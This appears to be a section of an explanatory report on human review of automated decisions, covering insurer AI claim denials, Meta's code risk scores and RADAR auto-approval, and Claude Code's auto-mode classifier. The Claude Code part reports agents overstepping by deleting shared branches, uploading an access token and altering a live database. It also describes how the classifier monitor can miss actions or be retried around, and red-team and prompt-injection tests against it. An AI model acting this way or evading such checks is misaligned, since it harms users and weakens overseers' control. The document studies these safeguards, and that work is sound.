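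The state laws also don't adjust the amount of review to the stakes. They require a clinician for every denial based on medical necessity, whether the patient stands to lose a vitamin D test or a cancer operation. The NAIC bulletin does adjust it, but leaves each insurer to work out how. Regulators may ask insurers for records of their testing, audits and monitoring, which gives them some way to check. In March 2026, 12 states were piloting a tool for these checks, and the NAIC expected to adopt it at its autumn meeting.

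The WISeR pilot applies in six states to a short list of original Medicare services that the government considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and knee arthroscopy for arthritis. Private companies use AI to help review requests, but only a licensed clinician can conclude that Medicare shouldn't pay. The pilot excludes emergency care and services where a long delay would put patients at substantial risk, so the choice of what to automate takes account of the stakes.

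Its weak point is that the companies earn a share of the spending they avert, adjusted for their performance on quality measures. A company can therefore gain when the software flags a case and the company's clinicians agree. Cigna says that its own medical directors had no incentive to deny claims and that the savings went to the employers and other clients who pay for the plans. Even if that is true, a monthly scorecard of their speed gave the doctors a reason to hurry, and signing the denial was the fastest way to handle a claim in PxDx.

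### How to tell a review from a signature

If the law doesn't set a standard, an insurer or regulator has to judge the quality of reviews from the records. Five measures help, but each can mislead when used alone.

**Time per case** is the easiest measure to collect, because most software already records it. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so a very short time is strong evidence that the doctor didn't read it. A short time can still be legitimate if the decision is simple, such as rejecting a duplicate bill. A long time is only weak evidence that the doctor read the file, since the case may have been left open on the screen while the doctor did something else.

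An average also doesn't show how review time was divided among claims. If Cigna's doctors had spent 0.2 seconds, the speed the former doctor described, on each of 99 claims and 100 seconds on one other, the average would still be about 1.2 seconds. A more useful log would record when the reviewer opened and closed each case, which documents they looked at, and how many cases they signed with one click.

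**The override rate** is also easy to collect, but a low rate can reflect either an accurate system or an inattentive reviewer. Insurers may still cite one as proof that their software works. Suppose the software at each of two insurers proposes 10,000 denials, and doctors at each override 90 of them, a rate of 0.9%. At the first insurer, 1% of the proposed denials are wrong and the doctors catch 90% of the mistakes, so 10 wrong denials go through. At the second, 18% are wrong and the doctors catch only 5% of the mistakes, so 1,710 go through.

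**Reversals on appeal** provide a second opinion only on the denials that patients challenge. Cigna estimated that just 5% of people would challenge a PxDx denial. Suppose 300,000 patients were denied, 15,000 appealed, and 12,000 won. Appeals would have reversed 80% of the challenged denials but only 4% of all denials, so the insurer and its critics could each cite the figure that favored them. The share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 4% to 99%, depending on how many of the 285,000 unchallenged denials were wrong.

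The best-known number about nH Predict is the "90% error rate" cited in social media posts (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*). The plaintiffs make the narrower allegation that patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time (Zachary, 2026, *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct*). People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all denials could be much lower.

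An appeal can succeed even if the reviewer made no mistake, because the patient's doctor sent a corrected code or new test results. It can also fail when the denial was wrong, as van Terheyden's first attempt shows.

A random sample avoids the problem of who chooses to appeal. The insurer could pick 300 denials at random, obtain the full medical records and have independent doctors decide each case without seeing the original decision. If the doctors disagreed with 30 of the denials, the insurer could estimate that about 10% of all its denials were wrong, with a likely range of roughly 7% to 14%. This assumes that the doctors are right, but it is far more informative than a range of 4% to 99%.

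**Seeded tests** measure the catch rate directly. The insurer plants denials it knows to be wrong in the review queue and counts how many the doctors overturn. It has to remove them afterwards so that nobody receives a letter about an invented claim. The measured rate will be too high if the planted errors are more obvious than real ones, or if doctors learn to recognise them. Small tests are also imprecise. If a doctor catches 18 out of 20, the measured rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 68%. The insurer should plant some correct denials too, because a doctor who overturned everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

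**A cap on cases per reviewer** can ensure there is time for each review, which matters because attention fades over a long session, but its effect depends on what the insurer caps. Cigna's limit of 50 claims at a time restricts the size of a batch, not the speed, so a doctor who clears a batch every ten seconds could still sign 18,000 denials an hour. A limit of 60 a day would leave eight minutes for each case in an eight-hour day, though a doctor could still rush through all 60. A strict cap also creates a backlog if the insurer doesn't hire more reviewers, so patients wait longer.

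When automation increases the number of decisions, a capped review team checks a smaller share of them. Insurance Thought Leadership describes an insurer whose AI raises output from 1,000 decisions a week to 5,000, while the review team stays the same size. If the team can review 100 a week, its share falls from 10% to 2%. A random sample of 100 still measures the error rate about as accurately, because accuracy depends mostly on the sample's size, not the share of decisions it covers. But the team will stop a much smaller share of the mistakes. An insurer that relies on those reviews to protect patients should therefore hire more reviewers or automate fewer decisions.

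Review time, override rates and seeded tests are more useful together. Suppose two doctors each spend six minutes on a case and override 1% of the denials. When 20 wrong denials are planted among their cases, the first doctor catches 17 and the second catches 4. The first doctor's low override rate probably means that the software is usually right. The second doctor may be careless, but may also be working from a screen that shows only the billing codes. Two former Cigna doctors complained that the claims they received lacked basic information about the patient. The insurer should check what the screen shows before it blames the doctor, because spending longer on the codes won't reveal a mistake that only the medical record would show.

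## How Meta holds back risky code changes

Large software companies now produce more code changes than their engineers can read closely, and nearly all of those changes are harmless. In Meta's data from 2023, about one change in 600 caused a serious outage. Meta therefore gives each change (a "diff") a diff risk score, which estimates how likely the change is to cause an outage. Meta first used the score to hold back the riskiest changes, and now also uses it to release the safest ones without human review.

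AI has made the shortage of reviewers worse. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes per developer rose 51% in a year, with AI agents responsible for over 80% of the increase. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. At Uber, the wait for a first review grew from three hours in 2024 to nine in 2026, according to the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026).

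### What the score predicts

*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes the score as it stood two years ago. The score predicts whether a change will cause a severe fault that affects users, including serious privacy, security and billing problems as well as ordinary outages. Meta trained the models on 855,282 changes made in one part of the company between January 2022 and May 2023, of which 1,981 had caused an outage.

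Meta could label these changes reliably because it investigates every outage and records what triggered it. Researchers who study software faults usually have to guess the cause from later repairs.

The model in use at the time was a logistic regression, which calculates a probability from about a dozen facts about a change, including its size, the author's experience and whether an earlier outage involved the same file. The model did not take the code itself as input, so it might flag a change that only added comments to a risky file.

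The score estimates the chance of an outage, p in the earlier inequality. Meta accounts for the loss, L, mainly by changing the threshold from one period to another:

| Period | Changes held |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | None |
| Weekend, when fewer engineers are available for repairs | Riskiest 5% |
| Medium impact on users | Riskiest 10% |
| High impact on users, such as around Black Friday | Riskiest 50% |

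This is more flexible than Canada's approach, which assigns each system a single level, but the threshold still depends more on the date than on the individual change. Two changes with the same score usually get the same treatment on a given day, even if one could interrupt payments and the other could only misplace a button.

An engineer whose change is held can wait for the period to end, rework the change to lower its score, or ask for an exception. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) reports that over three busy days in July 2023, an early version of the model flagged 26% of changes. Engineers released 8.8% of all changes by giving a pre-approved reason. They escalated another 1%, and just over a quarter of those were approved. About 17% of changes had to wait.

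### How many outages each threshold captures

Abreu and colleagues tested the score on 181,052 later changes, from July to October 2023, and 305 outages. They counted how many of the outage-causing changes each threshold would have held. The baseline was holding changes at random, which would capture 5% of outages at the 5% threshold, and likewise at the other thresholds.

| Changes held | Outages captured | Gain over random | Extra changes held per extra outage captured |
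|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 18.7% | 3.7 times | 159 |
| Riskiest 10% | 27.9% | 2.8 times | 323 |
| Riskiest 50% | 84.6% | 1.7 times | 419 |

The last column shows diminishing returns from holding more changes. The riskiest 5% of changes contain 57 outages, the next 5% contain 28, and the next 40% contain 173. The safest half still contains 47, or one for about every 1,900 changes. Extending the hold from 10% to 50% makes sense only if preventing an outage is worth delaying more than about 419 changes. The answer could easily differ between Black Friday and a quiet Sunday, when an outage would do less harm.

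These figures are upper limits on the catch rate, because an outage counts as captured if the hold would have delayed the change that caused it. If the engineer releases the same code on Monday, the outage happens then. Mockus and colleagues explain that weekend holds are mostly meant to delay faults until people are at work to fix them. During longer holds, Meta also wants engineers to make the change safer.

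Even so, the score was much better than the method it replaced, in which experts listed the parts of the codebase they considered dangerous. In a historical analysis, the experts' lists would have held back 27.3% of changes and caught 38% of outages, only 1.4 times as many as random selection. A regression that scored individual changes would have caught 60.8% of outages while holding back the same number of changes.

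In live use during the winter 2023 holiday period, Meta held 16% of changes. It released 42% more changes than in the previous winter and had 52% fewer outages. Mockus and colleagues credit the model, but a comparison of two winters can't separate the model's effect from that of other improvements in testing or staffing.

### Comparing the language models

Abreu and colleagues also tested language models, which can take the code itself as input. Meta trained one of these, StarBERT, on internal documents and code changes. It made two others, iCodeLlama and iDiffLlama, by training its open CodeLlama model further on the company's code, and it also trained iDiffLlama on past code changes. The researchers tested the two Llama models with and without fine-tuning, or extra training, on changes labelled by whether they had caused an outage.

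| Model | Captured at 5% | Captured at 10% | Captured at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 18.7% | 27.9% | 84.6% |
| StarBERT | 11.5% | 23.6% | 68.9% |
| iCodeLlama-34B, not fine-tuned | 10.8% | 18.0% | 69.2% |
| iCodeLlama-34B, fine-tuned | 23.6% | 35.7% | 83.0% |
| iDiffLlama-13B, not fine-tuned | 12.1% | 22.6% | 75.7% |
| iDiffLlama-13B, fine-tuned | 26.2% | 42.3% | 88.5% |

Both Llama models did worse than the regression until they were trained on past outages, so a general ability to read code wasn't enough. The fine-tuned iDiffLlama did best at every threshold, although it is less than half the size of iCodeLlama. It also beat the regression in another part of Meta, whose changes it had not been trained on, capturing 39.4% of outages at the 10% threshold compared with the regression's 26.3%.

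iDiffLlama's advantage over the regression is largest when Meta holds few changes. It captured 52% more outages than the regression at 10%, but only 5% more at 50%. Because it ranks more of the dangerous changes at the top, fewer remain to be found further down. Between the 10% and 50% thresholds, it did only about 1.2 times as well as random selection. A better model therefore gives Meta more reason to use short, selective holds and less reason to hold half of all changes.

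### From holding changes to approving them

By August 2025, Meta had built the score on a fine-tuned Llama model and found 19 uses for such risk tools, according to Meta (2025). During one major event in 2024, the score let engineers release more than 10,000 changes that an ordinary freeze would have blocked, with little effect on users.

A newer use of the risk score is to assign an extra reviewer to the riskiest 5% of changes. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-week randomised trial comparing 7,813 changes given an extra reviewer with 7,981 given the usual review. Code authors in the extra-reviewer group also saw a warning if they tried to release a change without resolving the risk, though they could override it by giving a reason. In this group, reviewers left 6% more comments, authors abandoned 13% more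 changes, and 9.6% more changes ended with a score below the high-risk threshold. Processing time rose by only 0.45%.

The trial didn't measure outages, and a lower score is weaker evidence than it seems, because authors may learn to lower the score without making the code safer. The trial was also probably too small to detect a modest fall in outages. If the riskiest 5% of changes still caused outages at the rate in iDiffLlama's 2023 test, the usual-review group would have caused about 70, enough to detect a halving but not a 10% fall.

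Meta has also begun to let software approve changes. Meta (2022) said that "every diff must be reviewed, without exception". By 2026, its RADAR system (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) could release some changes that no person had reviewed. RADAR checks finished changes, not each command an AI agent runs while writing them.

A change must pass several checks in turn. RADAR first checks who or what wrote it and excludes sensitive areas, such as code that affects financial reporting. The risk score must then be low enough. By default, human-written changes must be in the safest 5%, while those from automated tools with a good record can be anywhere in the safest half. Finally, a language model reviews the code and must rate its confidence that the change is safe at 8 out of 10 or higher. Any change with a warning sign goes to a person. Some AI tools also need 60 days without an outage and have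 a daily limit on releases.

Adams and colleagues report that RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and released 331,720 of them. Engineers reversed the reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and the reviewed changes had one-fiftieth the outage rate. Meta chose safer changes for RADAR to review, so these ratios don't show that it reviews better than people do. In the 2023 test, the half of changes that iDiffLlama rated safer had about an eighth of the riskier half's outage rate without any special review. Excluding sensitive code probably explains more of the difference.

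Meta later relaxed one of RADAR's thresholds from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues conclude that this did not reduce safety, but they give only a combined outage rate for the periods before and after. Experts at Meta examined RADAR's outages and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. If that is right, skipping human review did no harm in those cases, but the experts were judging with hindsight.

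Other organisations are adopting similar methods. PyTorch, an open-source AI project, now lets an AI reviewer approve changes from its own maintainers, and OpenAI and Anthropic describe comparable systems in which people still review risky changes, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026). In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), a risk model caught 79% of incident-causing changes in past data from Amazon's Prime Video, but the company had not yet tried it during live events. Prime Video uses its own definition of an incident, under which about 5% of its changes cause one, so its results aren't directly comparable with Meta's.

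### When output doubles and reviewers can't keep up

A company can also reduce human review without first deciding which changes need it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports on 802 developers at a mid-sized software company whose technology chief told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. They reached the target in April 2026, when the average active developer submitted 44 changes, up from 21 a month in early 2025.

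The number of code changes at the company grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. People reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%, while software reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. Reviewers left written comments on 21% of changes, down from 39%, and still approved about half without comment.

Because the total number of changes grew so much, the number without any human review rose roughly ninefold. Late in the study the company began approving some changes automatically, but He and colleagues don't describe a risk score like Meta's. They recommend deciding in advance which changes can skip human review, and tracking which code people no longer read.

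The share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But reversals are an incomplete measure of harm. Engineers often repair a fault with a new change instead of reversing the old one. Reversing a change that misplaced a button also counts the same as reversing one that caused a nationwide outage. And the share can fall while the number of reversals grows. He et al. estimate that reversals per developer rose 1.4-fold, less than the 1.8-fold rise in all changes.

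Some faults also take too long to appear. He and colleagues found no significant increase in bug fixes 7 and 14 days after AI-written changes. But *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that a Microsoft bug released in July 2026 went unnoticed for over three months before it contributed to a large outage in November. Microsoft said AI agents did not cause that outage, but a similar delay could hide faults in AI-written code.

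### What a score can't learn from past releases

A model trained on past outages will tend to flag changes that resemble the ones that caused those outages. The most important predictor in Meta's regressions was whether an earlier outage had involved the same file. A new service has no such history, and the regression that scored individual changes treated recently created files as safer. The 2024 models were also trained on code written before AI agents produced much of it, so they may miss mistakes typical of agents unless Meta retrains them. Changes to settings, another large source of outages, need separate models.

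*Catching Bugs Before They Land* (Thummala, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes another defence at Meta, which uses language models to write tests on the fly that catch bugs before release. This defence depends less on past outages, because a test can expose a fault even if nothing like it has caused an outage before.

The records can also be misleading about what makes code safe. Mockus and colleagues found that changes with more reviewers and better-tested files appeared riskier, probably because engineers give more scrutiny to code they already consider dangerous. Using these measures as predictors would imply that engineers should test less, so Meta chose other predictors for the version it deployed.

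Holding changes creates a similar problem, because the records don't show what a held change would have done if released as written. Suppose 2% of changes to a payments service would cause an outage if released that way. The model holds 500 of them, which would have caused 10 outages, and engineers fix all but one of the faults before release. The records now show one outage in 500 changes, close to the ordinary rate. A new model trained on those records could rate payments changes as safe and stop holding them, and the outages would return. If engineers abandon a held change instead of fixing it, there is no outcome to record.

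The bias was probably small in the 2024 test because Meta held no changes in ordinary periods, so it could see what risky ones did. The bias could grow now that the riskiest changes get an extra reviewer all year. Exceptions provide some evidence, but engineers request them when they are confident in their code, so those changes are probably safer than the rest.

A better source is a random control group, like the half of the changes in the trial that got only the usual review. Meta could keep a small group like this permanently and train new models on its outcomes. Some of these changes would cause outages, so the group should contain only changes that engineers can quickly reverse. The model would still learn little about the most dangerous changes.

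## How Claude Code moved from approval prompts to an automated check

Meta's risk score applies to finished code changes, but an AI agent runs commands on a real computer as it works and can do damage long before it finishes a change. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to handle this by asking the user to approve nearly every command. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second AI model checks the riskier commands instead of the user. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most subscribers in August, after an experiment in which the automated check stopped 89% of dangerous commands and paid testers stopped 14%.

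### Why the agent asked for permission

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI model that chooses its own steps and tools instead of following a fixed script. When a developer asks it to fix a failing test, the agent reads the code, edits a file, runs the test, looks at the error and tries again. While doing this, it might install a software package, delete old files or send code to the team's shared repository.

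Most of these steps are harmless, but some are hard to undo. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, describes incidents from the company's internal log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared repository. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic calls this behaviour "overeager" because the agent is trying to do the job but goes beyond what the user wanted. An agent can also misjudge how many people an action affects, pursue a goal of its own, or follow instructions an attacker has hidden in a file or web page (prompt injection).

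Claude Code originally asked users to approve every file edit and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), a default that Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes as "purposefully conservative". Users couldn't start a large task and walk away. Anthropic found that people use Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week, so they see many prompts, and by March they were approving 93% of them. Anthropic attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

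Users could avoid the prompts by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a command can reach, but they had to configure it for each new capability. They could also turn off the checks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. About 62% of users had at some point turned them off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. For these users, auto mode added a check where they had none.

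### Three tiers and a two-stage classifier

The March design sorts the agent's actions into three review tiers:

| Tier | Actions | Check before the action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading and searching files, other tools that can't change anything, and commands the user has allowed in advance | None |
| 2 | Creating and editing files inside the project | None, because version control lets the user see and undo the edits |
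| 3 | Everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project | An AI classifier allows or blocks the action |

The boundary between Tiers 2 and 3 depends mostly on whether the user can reverse a mistake. Version control can only restore committed work, so an edit can still destroy uncommitted changes. An edit can also cause harm later, when somebody runs the code. So if the agent writes a script and then tries to run it, the classifier judges what the script would do as well as the command that starts it.

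Some users had written rules broad enough to let the agent run any Python program without asking. Auto mode suspends these rules because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier.

This design only partly follows AWS's advice to leave such decisions to fixed rules. Fixed rules determine which actions reach the classifier, but the classifier, which is itself a language model, makes the final decision on them. To protect it from manipulation, Anthropic gives it the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. A hijacked agent therefore can't use its explanations to persuade the classifier to approve an action.

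Anthropic tested a version of the classifier that also received the agent's explanations and the results of its commands, but it was worse at catching overeager actions. Another version, which received only the commands, missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The chosen version doesn't receive command results, so if a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent looks up the job's number, the classifier can't check whether the agent found the right one.

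The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a one-word answer and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage reviews the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. This saves computing time because most actions pass the quick first stage.

| | Harmless actions blocked, of 10,000 real actions | Overeager actions missed, of 52 real ones | Data leaks missed, of 1,000 synthetic attempts |
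|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can release an action that the first has flagged, but it can't block one that the first has let through. It therefore reduces false positives and can only increase misses. Out of 10,000 harmless actions, the first stage would block about 850 and the two stages together about 40. Out of the 52 overeager actions, the first stage missed three or four and the full system missed nine. (No whole number out of 52 gives 6.6%, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.)

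Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the agent attempts something dangerous and how much harm that would do. Suppose one in 1,000 of the actions that reach the classifier is dangerous. Over 100,000 actions, the second stage would spare users about 8,100 needless blocks and let through about 10 more dangerous actions, or about one for every 800 blocks avoided. That is worthwhile if the typical dangerous action deletes a file that takes ten minutes to recreate, but not if it leaks a customer database. A system that matched its checks more closely to the stakes would skip the second stage for the most harmful actions. Anthropic has since moved some way towards this by adding "hard denies", a category of actions that the classifier is designed never to approve. It includes sending code or passwords outside the organisation, which a user can do only by leaving auto mode or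 running the command personally.

### What 52 actions can show

The classifier missed nine of 52 dangerous actions, or 17%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The test shows that the classifier misses far more than one dangerous action in 100 and catches well over half of them. It includes too few cases to show whether the classifier misses one in ten or one in four, or whether it is worse at catching deletions than leaked passwords.

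Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the set can't include dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used the set to tune the first stage and to choose what the classifier should read. Systems usually do better on cases they were tuned on than on new ones, so 17% may be too low.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history to do so. The classifier might treat the request as permission, even though the user never mentioned overwriting anything. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

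In March, Anthropic concluded that auto mode was a large improvement for people who had turned the checks off, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviewed each action.

### When the decision returns to a person

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal as the result of its command, along with an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. A false positive therefore usually means one retry, which is much less harmful than the wrongful refusals in the refund example. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code pauses auto mode and asks the user.

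According to Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode*, any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks, while the total keeps growing until it reaches twenty. Users can't change either limit, but they can open a list of recently blocked actions and approve one by hand.

Ordinary false positives should rarely trigger either limit. At a rate of 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 harmless actions to produce twenty false blocks, and three in a row would be extremely unlikely if the errors were independent. Repeated blocks therefore suggest a lasting problem. Anthropic usually attributes them to the classifier lacking information about the user's own servers and services, which it treats as external until someone lists them. The other possibility is that the agent keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want. However, the limits count only blocks, so they don't bring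 a dangerous action to a person's attention if the classifier allows it on the first attempt.

In March, Claude Code ended an unattended session when it reached a limit. By September, it refused the action and let the agent continue. This change lets overnight jobs keep running, but it also removes the escalation and gives the agent more chances to find a version of the action that the classifier misses.

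Auto mode's default rules also block the agent from turning off logging, and later versions block it from altering the stored transcript of its session. Like append-only storage, this makes it harder for the agent to edit the record used to review it.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

On August 7, 2026, Anthropic published its evidence for making auto mode the default. By then users were approving 97% of permission prompts, but they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work.

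Anthropic accepts that most of the commands were probably safe, so a 3% override rate doesn't by itself show that anyone was careless. The contrast with plans is more informative, because it suggests that users engage when the question is about the whole task. But it doesn't show that they are better at spotting danger in a plan. Users reject a plan by choosing "No, keep planning" and telling Claude what to change, so many rejections are probably about preferences for the software rather than safety.

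To measure how much attention people paid to permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and had them work with the agent in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier.

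The published totals are enough to work out how the two sets of decisions overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers' catch rate was 13.6%, and the classifier's was 89.0%. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the catch rate only to 89.6%, because the testers stopped just six (5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They would have stopped about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's. The commands that the classifier missed were probably harder for people to recognise too, much as the same brain scans fooled several AI models in the Stanford study.

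Testers who encountered the dangerous command early in their session stopped it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. If d falls from 0.17 to 0.05 in the earlier inequality, a mistake must do 3.4 times as much harm for a review to be worthwhile.

This decline looks like approval fatigue, but some of it may reflect which testers were left, unless the vendor randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who click without reading get through more prompts and would be overrepresented among testers who had answered 50. Fatigue also can't explain most of the failures, because about five in six testers who saw the dangerous command early still approved it. They may not have understood the command, or they may have trusted the agent from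 the start, which would be automation bias.

### How far the result extends to real work

The testers had little to lose because they were working in an artificial project, not on their own code, and wouldn't have to undo a deletion they approved. A developer with access to a company's live database has more reason to read the prompt. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual. The 13.6% figure is good evidence that routine clicking is a weak safeguard, but it doesn't estimate how well an experienced engineer reviews a change she knows is dangerous.

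The test of the classifier has limits too. The commands were clearly dangerous, whereas judging the 52 overeager actions depended on whether the user had consented, which is the hardest question for the classifier. The lower miss rate in August, 11% compared with 17%, therefore doesn't show that the classifier had improved. If the vendor drew on a short list of commands, the 1,053 trials tested the classifier on little more than that list. Anthropic also compared only catch rates, so the result is meaningful only alongside the low false positive rate from March.

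Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let it analyse their data. An AI model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A 0 meant a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, a 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and a 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company. This severity scale comes close to measuring the stakes of a decision, but the model applied it after the action. Harm of 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity.

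These are real consequences, which the experiment couldn't measure, but users weren't randomly assigned to a mode. Anthropic recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, so users who followed that advice would have had more opportunities to cause serious harm in manual mode, however carefully they read the prompts. Auto mode also suspends the broad rules that let some commands run without a prompt, so part of the gap may come from commands that ran unreviewed in manual mode.

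The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. If both modes had the same total number of sessions, but the systems flagged 1,000 in manual mode and 3,000 in auto mode, then 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would have contained serious harm, making auto mode slightly worse. Harm per 1,000 sessions or per 1,000 commands would be a better comparison, and a trial that randomly assigned willing users to one mode or the other would be better still.

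### Tests against attackers

Two outside firms tested auto mode against attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the successful ones. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, and Apollo retested it on attacks it had not shared with Anthropic. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had caught before. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Because the classifier improved on unseen attacks, the changes evidently did more than fit it to the examples Anthropic had received.

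Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode against prompt injection. Trajectory Labs tried 72 scenarios ten times each on three Claude models, and none of the 720 attempts on any model succeeded. But even with all the checks turned off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. Nearly all of the protection came from the models themselves, so the test could show very little about what auto mode added. Because the ten attempts at each scenario are not independent, the rule for error-free samples applies to the 72 scenarios rather than the 720 attempts, and the true success rate for scenarios of this kind could be as high as about 4%.

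Anthropic ran or paid for the studies behind the new default, and it sells a product that people can use more when it interrupts them less. This is a reason to want someone else to repeat the work, though not to dismiss a gap as large as 89% against 14%. The software developer Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval in his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which takes its title from Anthropic's announcement. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, asks for more independent confirmation, and doubts that any version could stop every attack hidden in third-party software.

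### The new default and its exceptions

Anthropic introduced auto mode in the last full week of March as a research preview for its Team plan. It extended the mode to the cheaper Pro plan in May, and to customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services in June (Anthropic, 2026). Auto mode became the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, according to *PSA* on the technology site 9to5Mac (Hall, 2026). In October, Anthropic announced that it would also become the default for new sessions in most of its other Claude apps on those plans.

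By December, auto mode was the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the code editor VS Code on every plan, according to the current version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Users can still choose manual approval, and administrators can turn auto mode off for a whole organisation.

The check can now run on Anthropic's servers, according to the *Claude Code changelog*. Since November 6, if a customer has turned off telemetry and the server can't check an action, Claude Code by default asks the user or refuses the action. A software failure therefore leads to more caution, as it did in the Swedish screening trial.

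Anthropic has also tightened some rules and loosened others. Later versions block the agent from merging a code change that no person has approved and from disabling a test that guards a security feature. But they allow it to send code straight to a project's main branch, which the March version blocked, as long as the code doesn't break another rule.

Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that serve real customers). Its *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer at the robotics company Nuro who uses auto mode for all his coding but returns to manual review when the agent comments on other people's work.

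This advice conflicts somewhat with the experiment, in which people were much worse than the classifier at stopping dangerous commands. It makes more sense if the person reviews only a few selected actions. Users can write "ask" rules that require their approval for a particular kind of command while everything else stays in auto mode, which avoids the 50 routine prompts beforehand. But the early testers still caught only about 17%, so reducing the number of prompts may not be enough. The documented order of checks also suggests that a command matching an ask rule goes to the user without passing through the classifier. For a production change, requiring both the classifier's check and the user's approval would be safer.

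### Does overseeing agents erode the skill it needs?

Auto mode reduces the number of approval prompts because people don't pay enough attention to them. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) instead blame the way companies design agents, and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer".

With current designs, a developer has to pursue her own goal while also judging each of the agent's steps, keeping track of its plan and anticipating side effects. The agent produces output faster than she can read it. People under that load fall back on rules of thumb. In one study, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

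In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is for the rare case the machine can't handle. Mitchell and colleagues expect the same to happen to developers who no longer write or closely read code. New programmers are a particular worry because they may never learn enough to notice a mistake.

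Finally, they describe a possible feedback loop, since companies use people's approvals to evaluate and train AI systems. If tired users approve whatever sounds fluent and confident, training could favour plans that are easy to approve over sound ones, and the easily approved plans would make users even less attentive.

The argument's claims have different amounts of support. Anthropic's experiment is some evidence that people get less careful within a session, but it didn't test the more serious claim that developers lose skill over months. Mitchell and colleagues base that claim on research into other kinds of automation, developers' own accounts, and early studies of tasks such as writing essays with a chatbot. These make the claim plausible, but a direct test would measure how many planted errors the same developers catch before and after six months with an agent, and compare them with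 developers who worked without one. Mitchell and colleagues present the feedback loop, which is a hypothesis about training, as a potential risk.

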